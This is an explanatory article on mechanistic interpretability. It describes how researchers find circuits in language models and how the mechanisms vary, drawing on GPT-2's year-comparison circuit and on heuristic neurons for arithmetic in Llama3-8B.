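# How language models use different mechanisms for different sums and different facts

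## How a mechanism is found, and what it means for it to vary

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, completes "226 − 68 =" with 158 and "21 + 17 =" with 38. Models of this kind also complete "The capital of France is" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. All four answers are correct, but they don't show whether a model does the same thing each time. It may use one procedure for both sums, or it may use quite different neurons for subtraction and addition. It also may or may not retrieve a country's capital the same way it retrieves a landmark's location.

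Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to settle such questions by looking inside the model to find which parts produce an answer and what those parts compute. The parts and their computation together are the mechanism. How much the mechanism varies affects what we can expect from the model on untested inputs. A general procedure for subtraction should work for any two numbers, whereas a collection of special cases will fail where no case applies.

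Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with 0.1 to 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers can inspect every number in them. These models are far weaker than the strongest models of 2026, and a mechanism found in a small model may not exist in a large one.

### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens. Each token position has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts as a stored representation of the token. Every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and stress that it is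 just the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Most of the methods below depend on this, because researchers can examine each term of the sum separately.

Layers contain two sorts of component. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

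The weights $A_{ij}$, which add up to 1, determine where the head copies from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. In "226 − 68 =", the model has to produce its answer at the equals sign. The initial vector there contains no information about the operands, 226 and 68, so attention heads have to bring it over.

The other component is the feed-forward network, or MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron is a pair of vectors, a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$. The neuron's activation $a_n$ depends on how well the residual stream $x$ matches the key, and the activation scales the value:

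$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n a_n v_n, \qquad a_n = g(x \cdot k_n)$$

Here $g$ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 adds half of its value vector to the residual stream, and a neuron with an activation of 0 adds nothing. (Newer models often compute $a_n$ in a more elaborate way, but the output is still a sum of activations times value vectors.)

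To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues picked 160 of them at random from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 passages of text that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One neuron responded to passages that end in a time range, such as opening hours, and another to passages about television shows. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes similar neurons for arithmetic, called heuristic neurons, including one in Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. But a single neuron seldom determines the outcome. In Geva and colleagues' model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least roughly 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

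At the end, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The result is a score for each token in the vocabulary, its logit, and a standard function (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out:

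$$\text{logits} = x_0 W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}\, W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \text{MLP}\, W_U$$

where $x_0$ is the initial vector. The equation leaves out a rescaling step that analysts usually treat as a constant.

Logits are better than probabilities for measuring how much each component contributes. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the logit's starting value. They prefer to use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

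### Reading the residual stream

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the researcher nostalgebraist. It multiplies the residual stream from partway through the model by $W_U$, as though it were the final one, to show which tokens score highest. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the first layers tended to give nonsense or words of roughly the right type. A decent guess usually appeared around the middle, and later layers refined it. In one exception, a passage that called for repeating the word "plasma", the word appeared only in the very last layers, although the model must have carried it along in some form. The lens therefore misses information that does not yet resemble an output token, and nostalgebraist warned that it gives only a partial picture.

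Direct logit attribution applies the same multiplication to the output of a single component instead of the running total. If one MLP adds 1.5 to the logit of 158 and 0.2 to the logit of 38, it directly contributes 1.3 to the logit difference. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses this method on factual recall.

Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. A head that copies 226 to the equals sign may add nothing directly to the logit of 158 and still be necessary, because later MLPs need what it copied. The method can also give a component too much credit. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) identified heads in a four-layer model that consistently remove the output of earlier heads from the residual stream (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*). An earlier head can therefore appear to raise a token's logit strongly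 even though later heads remove nearly all of its contribution.

### Interfering with a component

To find out whether the answer depends on a component, researchers change the component and see what happens. In activation patching they replace its activation with the value that it has on another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues did this with pairs of sums:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save the output of every head and MLP at every position.
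2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but swap in the saved output for one component at one position.
3. Compare the probabilities of 158 and 38 with those from an undisturbed run.
4. Do the same for the other components and positions, and for many other pairs of prompts.

They measure the effect by averaging two relative changes, one for each answer. In an invented example, the patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The fall counts as (0.8 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1 and the rise as (0.03 − 0.01)/0.01 = 2, so the effect is 1.5.

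The procedure is the same for facts. An example in *PatchLens* (2026) copies an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation is sufficient to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

But it can only reveal what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that comparing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre picks out components that deal with the landmark. If both prompts are about the Colosseum, but one asks for its city and the other for its country, the comparison picks out components that select which attribute to retrieve. The two sums above differ in both operands, the operator and the result, so a large effect doesn't show which of these the component handles. Swapping between "226 − 68 =" and "226 − 69 =" would test a much narrower difference.

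The direction of the swap also matters, because a component can look irrelevant in one direction and crucial in the other. Suppose either of two heads can supply the information for an answer. If researchers spoil one of them in a healthy run, the answer survives, because the other head still supplies the information. If they start from a run on the wrong prompt and restore one head, the right answer comes back. If the answer instead needs both heads, spoiling either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

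Ordinary patching lets the altered output reach every later component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which sends the altered output only along a chosen route. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied it to prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. To test whether the MLP in layer 10 acts on the logits directly, they computed its output for a prompt with 1701 in place of 1732 and sent that output only to the logits, while layer 11 still received the normal one. If the prediction changes, the direct route must be responsible.

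Ablation is cruder, since it removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual average. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Mean ablation removes only information that varies across the set. If every prompt in the set is a subtraction, a head that passes on the minus sign will still do so after mean ablation, and the experiment will not detect that part of its function.

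### Circuit faithfulness

With an importance score for each component, or for each connection between components, researchers keep the highest-scoring ones and call the result a circuit. The claim is that this subset of the model suffices for the task. To test it, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the performance remains:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

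Here $m$ is a measure of performance, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the logit difference between 158 and 38 is 5.0 in the full model, 1.0 with everything ablated and 4.2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.2 − 1.0)/(5.0 − 1.0) = 0.8. Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuits in Llama3-8B, using a normalised logit of the correct answer as $m$.

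*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) notes that the faithfulness score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the circuit alone reached 5.4 in the example, its faithfulness would be 1.1. A score above 1 can occur when the ablation removes components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2.

Definitions of faithfulness also differ. Wang and colleagues did not subtract the fully ablated baseline, so their formula would give the invented circuit a score of 4.2/5.0, or 0.84. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier works and found that no two used the same procedure. They differed in what they ablated, in the replacement value or in the token positions. The scores of well-known circuits changed a great deal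 with these choices. A fall in faithfulness between two sets of prompts is therefore evidence about the model only if the ablation method stayed the same.

### What an average hides

According to Rai and colleagues, researchers usually find a circuit by computing an importance score for each connection on each prompt, averaging the scores over the whole dataset, and keeping the top-ranked connections until faithfulness reaches a target, generally at least 80%. This procedure does not include checking whether the model handles all the prompts in the same way.

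An invented example with neurons shows what can go wrong. The numbers are importance scores.

| Prompt | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 226 − 68 = | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 240 − 75 = | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 45 − 12 = | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 60 − 31 = | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only neuron C is moderately important for all four sums; A matters a lot for two of them and B for the other two. Averaging makes all three look moderately important for subtraction. High faithfulness would not expose this mistake, because a circuit with all three neurons contains whatever each prompt needs. Rai and colleagues obtained such a circuit when they deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset. If a neuron scored 0.8 on one prompt in twenty and zero on the rest, its average would be only 0.04, and it would probably be left out of the circuit.

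In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much the important components differ from prompt to prompt. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they listed the top 10% of components by importance, then calculated what share of them also made the list for at least half of the prompts. The median share was 88.6% when the components were whole attention heads and whole MLPs, but 3.9% when they were single neurons.

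Some of that gap arises because an MLP contains thousands of neurons and counts as important no matter which of them produced the effect. Noise may also contribute. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is more than 20,000, and most of those presumably have tiny effects, so their ranking changes easily. But shorter lists also showed far less reuse for neurons than for whole components, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

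Li and Subramani's comparison of two scoring methods is more worrying, because changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Both methods use shortcuts that avoid a separate run for every component. For the same model and task, the two methods gave circuits of heads and MLPs with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

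### Three kinds of variation

Even if the scores for neurons A and B are sound and the two neurons do matter for different sums, there could be several explanations, and each requires different evidence.

In the mildest form of variation, the same parts follow the same rule and only their activations differ. For example, a head that copies the first operand to the equals sign copies 226 in one prompt and 21 in another, but this would still count as one mechanism. To establish this, researchers need to show that the same components matter for both sets of prompts, that a single description of each component predicts its activation on both, and that a circuit found on one set still accounts for the model's behaviour on the other. Heuristic neurons are harder to classify because the list of important neurons changes between prompts while the list of important MLPs may stay the same. The neuron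 for results between 150 and 180, for instance, is active for 226 − 68 but should be silent for 45 − 12. Whether the parts are "the same" therefore depends on the size of the parts being compared, which any report of variation has to specify.

Different parts of a model can also carry out the same computation. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should predict Mary, and Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated those heads, other heads that are normally idle took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for the share of a lost contribution that such backups restore. Because the ablation itself caused the switch, this case proves only that a model can contain duplicates. To show that a model switches between duplicates from one prompt to the next, one would need to find that the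 important parts overlap little between prompts, and then prove that those parts take in the same information and have the same effect. The most convincing test would be to replace the output of one part with that of the other and check that the model still gives the right answer.

Finally, the computation itself may differ even when the components stay the same. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits one prompt at a time on the same task with names, looking at both the components and the signals that pass between them. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names. The heads received systematically different signals in each group, which amounts to different ways of working out the right name. When they ran the task in four languages, the components recurred but the signals were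 often specific to the language, so comparing only the components would have missed most of this variation.

Failed transfer does not prove that a model uses different computations. If the circuit for one set of prompts works on a second set, but the second set's circuit fails on the first, then one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap, as Rai and colleagues note. They regard failure in both directions as the strongest sign of distinct mechanisms. But a circuit is a list of parts and connections, so two circuits could also fail on each other's prompts because different parts do the same job. To rule that out, researchers have to identify the intermediate quantities the model uses and show that changing one of them alters the answer for one set of prompts but not the other. This is hard even in small models. Franco and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions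 of the signals they traced, and the descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

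## How GPT-2 picks a later year

In 2023, Hanna and colleagues traced number comparison to a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It was one of the first mathematical abilities that researchers traced to a circuit in a language model trained on ordinary text. They studied a narrow task in a tiny model, but they followed the computation from whole layers down to single neurons, and other researchers have since reanalysed the circuit with several other methods. The circuit is therefore a convenient first case for studying what changes inside a model when the numbers change.

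### The task

Every prompt follows the template "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with one of 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as "siege" or "marriage". GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into two tokens, 17 and 32, but keeps very common years such as 1700 as one. The researchers left those years out and used start years ending in 02 to 98.

Their main measure is the probability difference. If $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit ending $y$, then

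$$\text{PD} = \sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

The score is 1 if all the probability is on later years and −1 if it is all on years that are too early. GPT-2 averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. A model could score well by always answering 99, so the researchers also compared the probabilities of the years just after and just before the start year. The year after received 6.0 percentage points more on average, which shows that the answer changes with the start year. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because few wars or sieges in the training text last longer.

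For patching, the researchers replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01. Almost any ending is valid after 1701, so a component that receives this input will make the endings 02 to 32 more likely along with the later ones, even though 02 to 32 are wrong when the start year is 1732. Because the two prompts differ only in the start year, the comparison will miss components that just recognise that the sentence is about a span of time.

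### From the start year to the answer

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Hanna and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards with path patching. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects, together with one head in layer 9. Further back, the search turned up seven heads in layers 5 to 9 that bring the 32 to the end of the prompt. For the 1732 prompt, the circuit works roughly as follows:

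1. At the position of the token 32, the MLPs in layers 0 to 3 and a few heads in layer 0 process the token.
2. The seven heads attend from the last position to the 32 and copy it over. When the researchers applied the logit lens to such heads, the start year itself scored higher than any other token in the vocabulary. The heads deliver the operand, not the answer.
3. MLP 8 also marks the start year and shows no preference for later years. It mostly affects the answer through the MLPs after it.
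4. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above 32.
5. MLP 11 does much the same, but only for roughly the next 50 years.

To separate the routes, the researchers fed the 01 prompt into one route at a time and measured how far performance fell.

| MLP | Direct route to the logits | Route through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is the last MLP, so it cannot act through a later one. GPT-2 thus spreads the "greater than" comparison over three layers.

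To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers gave the real prompt only to the paths in the circuit and the 01 prompt to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they reversed the prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%. That is hardly better than giving the whole model the wrong year, which produced −46% on a similar dataset in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). With −46% as the baseline in the usual faithfulness formula, the circuit scores about 0.93 instead of 0.89. So for this template the circuit is very nearly sufficient, and the model can't do the task without it.

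Even the heads attend to the year token more strongly for some start years than for others, and their attention is rather low for 01. Corrupting the signals that determine where the heads attend reduced the circuit's performance by about 15%, whereas corrupting what they copy ruined it.

### Why one neuron isn't enough

Because a neuron's activation $a_n$ only scales its value vector $v_n$, its direct contribution to the logit of ending $y$ after start year $s$ is

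$$c_n(s, y) = a_n(s)\, w_n(y), \qquad w_n = v_n W_U$$

The start year affects only $a_n$, so it can strengthen or weaken the pattern $w_n$ over possible endings but can't change its shape. An imaginary neuron that raises the endings 50 to 99 would be ideal for a war that began in 1749. For 1732 it would fail to raise 33 to 49, and for 1770 it would wrongly raise 50 to 70. "Greater than" needs a step that moves with the start year, but a single neuron's step, if it has one, stays in a fixed place.

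Several neurons together can move the step if they are active for different start years. Suppose one neuron raises endings above 35 and is active for start years in the 1730s, while another raises endings above 65 and is active for the 1760s. Their sum has a step in about the right place for both decades. More neurons give a finer approximation. The table of one neuron's contributions has rank 1. A table with an exact step for each of the 97 start years has rank 97, so producing it would take at least 97 neurons. The model can use fewer because a rough step already puts most of the probability on valid years.

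GPT-2's neurons fit this account. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct route to the output from each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10, and patching most of them made almost no difference. None of the important neurons computes "greater than" alone. The ten strongest compute it imperfectly when their outputs are summed, and the summed output of the top 100 or 200 rises consistently between the start year and the following year.

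The strongest neurons also differ in how their effects depend on the start year. The fourth strongest raises the scores of later endings for every start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50, but has a distinct pattern for the others. The tenth lowers the scores of all endings when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century, when few valid answers remain. The third strongest neuron therefore doesn't matter for 1732 but may well matter for 1770, although the model uses the same four MLPs for both.

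This is evidence that the start year changes which neurons matter, but it doesn't show by how much. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect across the whole dataset and did not ablate them separately for each start year.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the same MLP using features instead of neurons. These features are the units of a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. The researchers ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and looked at the features in MLP 10 whose activations varied most. These features respond to start years in a certain range and raise the model's scores for the years that follow. A handful of features recovers most of the model's performance, and matching that takes many more neurons. This advantage ended at the 24th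 feature, which raises the scores for all endings about equally and made performance drop sharply until the researchers removed it.

The transcoder features divide up the work by range more cleanly than the neurons do. This may be partly because training rewards a transcoder for using few features. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP's performance, so the range features only approximate what MLP 10 does.

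### Does the order of the years matter?

Hanna and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 stores years in order, as a model that compares numbers might be expected to do. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotted along the top two directions, the inputs to the MLPs lie in order of the start year. The outputs of a layer-7 head in the circuit are also in order, but those of a layer-7 head outside it are not. Much of the order already exists in the stored vectors for the year tokens, although 02 to 09 form a separate cluster there.

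The experiments give little evidence that the MLPs use this order to make the comparison. Performance barely changed when the researchers removed the directions they had found. When they erased everything about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%. It fell much further, to −36.6%, when the whole circuit received the wrong year. The MLPs may use the year in some non-linear form, or the ordering may be partly a by-product of training that the comparison doesn't need.

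### Prompts that share the circuit, and prompts that should

Hanna and colleagues tried three other kinds of prompt for which a larger number is a reasonable answer. GPT-2 did well on all of them, with a probability difference of at least 69%. The researchers then ablated every connection outside the original circuit to see how much of the performance remained.

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
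|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| The price range of a luxury item, from 17YY to 17 | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

For the list of years, GPT-2 uses the whole original circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding these raised recovery to 90.3%. MLPs 8 to 11 still make the comparison. The sentence template may matter more than these three tests suggest, since evidence from 2026 indicates that greater-than circuits differ between templates.

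On other prompts, GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit even though the circuit would help. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", it always repeats YY. After a descending list of years, it gives about equal probability to years before and after the last one, and it can't continue "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" with 05. The researchers found that these prompts depend on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs.

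GPT-2 also makes the opposite mistake, giving a higher number where a lower one is correct. It does this for "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" and for wars that lasted "from the year 7YY BC to the year 7". Patching the original circuit's components with the 01 prompt improved the answers in both cases, which shows that the circuit is responsible. The circuit is also active on short lists of random years, which GPT-2 tends to continue with a higher number although nothing in the list requires one. This tendency weakens as the list grows and disappears by 20 numbers.

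Hanna and colleagues place this mechanism somewhere between a general ability to compare numbers and a memory of which years come after which. The circuit could be a lookup table, in which the heads deliver "32" and the MLPs raise the probability of the years memorised as later. GPT-2's failure at "smaller than" and the weak evidence for the ordered representations both support that reading. But the circuit also picks out the relevant number in a sentence about a war, a price range or a list and applies the same comparison to it, which is sophisticated for a memory. The neurons don't settle the matter, because a table and an approximate rule could both consist of fixed patterns that different start years switch on. Testing the model on unfamiliar numbers would also be difficult, because there are only a hundred two-digit endings and all of them presumably appeared in GPT-2's training data.

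### What automated searches recover

The greater-than circuit soon became a standard test for programs that search for circuits automatically. *IBCircuit* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) still use it, and *Beyond Patching* uses both the year and the price versions.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reported an early success with ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and removes each connection if doing so changes the result by less than a set threshold. It kept 68 of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

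This agreement depends a lot on the settings. Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and measured how well the algorithm separates connections in the hand-found circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The algorithm scored 0.853 using the change in the model's whole output distribution to assess each removal, but only 0.461 using the probability difference. The run that found the 68 connections used the probability difference, so its threshold was a fortunate choice. The hand-found circuit was also partly a judgement call, because the researchers had to turn the published diagram into a list of 262 connections, and they left out many early ones that would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit.

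Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), it matched the hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC did. But when Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov took the smallest circuit from this method that included at least 90% of the hand-found components, its faithfulness was only 51%. Presumably it lacked some of the crucial connections between those components.

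They then used more faithful circuits to compare the year, price and list versions of the task. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of parts the two circuits share by the number that appear in either one. The result was at least 0.6 for components and about 0.4 for connections, and each circuit worked well on the other versions' prompts. This supports the 2023 finding that the circuits are similar but not identical.

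Other programs search only for attention heads and leave all the MLPs intact. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) obtained a probability difference of 0.761 with about 5.5% of GPT-2's heads. Under the same conditions, the hand-found heads scored 0.768 and the full model 0.817. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) reached 76.5%, compared with 77.0% for the full model on their data and 71.3% for the hand-found circuit. But their circuit has 29 heads, about three times as many as the hand-found one. Several are in layers 10 and 11, where the original analysis attributed the computation to the MLPs, and O'Neill and Bui suspect that the MLPs do perform most of it.

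These comparisons use different versions of the reference circuit. The 2023 circuit for year spans has seven heads that carry the start year, but Hsu and colleagues list eight and O'Neill and Bui count nine. The extra head in Hsu and colleagues' list, head 1 in layer 6, is one of the two that the original researchers added only for lists of years.

A circuit's performance on new prompts is perhaps a better test than its resemblance to a disputed reference. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a method that learns which connections to switch off. The researchers used five sentence templates and kept separate prompts for the final test. The circuits this method found reproduced GPT-2's output on the greater-than task considerably better than those from ACDC or edge attribution patching, especially when few connections remained.

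All of these searches either treat an MLP as a single unit or leave it intact, so they can't detect a change in which of its neurons are involved. The 2023 analysis found most of the variation with the start year in those neurons.

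## Arithmetic by many small rules

GPT-2 only has to favour later years, so neurons that produce a rough step are good enough. But a subtraction has only one right answer, so a model that answers "226 − 68 =" with 157 is wrong. Nikankin and colleagues investigated how neurons that each respond to a broad numerical pattern could produce an exact answer. They concluded that a model combines many simple rules, or heuristics, each covering only some of the possible sums, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". They distinguish it from an algorithm, which would follow the same steps for any operands, and from memorisation, which would store each sum with its answer.

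Their most detailed results are for Llama3-8B. They repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B and on two older open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

### The sums and the circuit

Each prompt is two whole numbers from 0 to 300 with an operator between them and an equals sign at the end. The prompts include no worked examples, since these might bring in components unrelated to arithmetic. Division ignores the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 counts as 11. The researchers left out problems with negative answers and those whose answers need more than one token, which means answers above 1,000 in the Llama models and above 520 in the other two.

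They used 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. This restriction matters little for the Llama models but a lot for the others, as their accuracy on the whole range of sums shows:

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
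| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two weaker models look good at division because half of the permitted divisions have the answer 0. They get most problems with the other operators wrong, and their circuits for those operators describe only how they reach the correct answers.

In Llama3-8B, the circuit works in three stages:

1. At the positions of the operands and the operator, the first MLP adds numerical information to each token. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, another to numbers near 17 or 170, and another to numbers that end in 8.
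2. A few attention heads copy this information to the equals sign. For all four operators, one head copies the first operand, one the operator and one the second operand.
3. At the equals sign, the MLPs from layer 16 onwards combine what the heads have delivered and raise the logit of the answer.

The three heads deliver the tokens separately. When the researchers stopped earlier heads from moving information to the positions that these heads copy from, the circuit performed as well as before, so the copied vectors contain no partial calculation. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the answer from the residual stream. It succeeded only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 onwards. The MLPs in the second half of the model therefore seem to do most of the computation that combines the two operands into a result.

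Only a few of the neurons in these layers matter. Nikankin and colleagues patched each neuron individually, kept the 200 with the largest effect in each layer (about 1.5%), and replaced the rest with their average activations. Faithfulness remained high. Across 16 layers, this amounts to 3,200 neurons for each operator. There are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, so each neuron has to be used for many sums.

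### What changes with the operator

Addition, subtraction and division each need only six attention heads for a faithfulness of 0.96 to 0.98. Multiplication needs 20 heads and reaches only 0.90. Addition and subtraction share four of their six heads.

Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, which seems to overstate the difference. The figure apparently comes from comparing operators in pairs, where the neurons that matter for both make up, on average, 54% of those that matter for either. If two sets of 3,200 neurons share 2,240, they contain 4,160 different neurons in total, and 2,240 is 54% of 4,160. So about 70% of one operator's important neurons also matter for any given other operator, and at most about 30% can be unique to the first. The overlap expected by chance is around 1.5%.

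A neuron shared by both operators may follow a different rule for each, so the researchers analysed each operator separately. In multiplication, a neuron in layer 30 is active when either operand is divisible by 13, and the numbers it promotes most include multiples of 13 such as 585, 936 and 546. This rule works for multiplication but would fail for addition, since 13 + 1 is not a multiple of 13.

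### The types of rule

By looking at which operands activate each neuron, Nikankin and colleagues arrived at five types of heuristic. These are examples from Llama3-8B:

| Type | Condition | Example neuron | Numbers it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A value lies in a certain interval | Addition, result from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Remainder | A value leaves a certain remainder after division | Subtraction, result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
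| Digit pattern | A value has certain digits in certain places | Addition, result with 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
| Equal operands | Both operands are the same | Subtraction | 0, 000, 006 |
| Multiple results | The result belongs to a set of two to four unrelated numbers | Division, result 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770 |

The value in the first three types can be an operand or the result. The last type exists only for division. Remainders after division by 10 or 100 count as digit patterns because they are the last one or two digits.

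The researchers also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic neuron responds to both operands, and its value vector raises the logits of matching answers. The neuron for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 is direct. An indirect heuristic neuron responds to only one operand, and its value vector often contains information for later layers instead of an answer. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to additions in which the first operand is at most 50. The numbers whose logits it raises most are 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection with such sums.

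### How a neuron gets its label

An algorithm compares every important neuron with every rule. For a direct heuristic, it works as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands.
2. Apply the logit lens to the neuron's value vector to see how much it raises each number. For each pair of operands, multiply the activation by the logit of the right answer. The product is the neuron's contribution to that answer.
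3. List all the prompts that satisfy the rule, and call their number $k$.
4. List the $k$ prompts to which the neuron contributes most.
5. Calculate the share of prompts that are on both lists. If it is at least 0.6, the neuron receives the label.

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{prompts that satisfy the rule} \,\cap\, \text{neuron's top } k \text{ prompts}|}{k}$$

For an indirect heuristic, the algorithm uses only the activations. It can give a neuron several labels, and in Llama3-8B it gave at least one to 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator.

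The 0.6 threshold allows many exceptions. With operands from 0 to 300, there are 4,216 subtractions with a result from 150 to 180. A neuron can get the label for this range if 2,530 of its top 4,216 prompts have such a result, even though the other 1,686 don't. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating false labels by hand, because there is no independent record of what each neuron does.

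The same score is also stronger evidence for some rules than for others. Results from 150 to 180 make up about 9% of the possible subtractions, so an unrelated neuron would score around 0.09 on that rule, and 0.6 is strong evidence. But half of all additions have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule. About three quarters of products are even, so a neuron whose activation is unrelated to evenness would score roughly 0.75 for "even result" in multiplication and pass. The algorithm, as Nikankin and colleagues describe it, doesn't correct for this, so the 91% includes some labels that are very weak evidence of what a neuron does.

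*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) later applied the method to neurons in the same model that also matter for word problems and code. The method labelled all 733 neurons for multiplication, but 594 of 784 for addition (76%) and 424 of 768 for division (55%). The full coverage for multiplication may be partly because it is easy to score well on even products.

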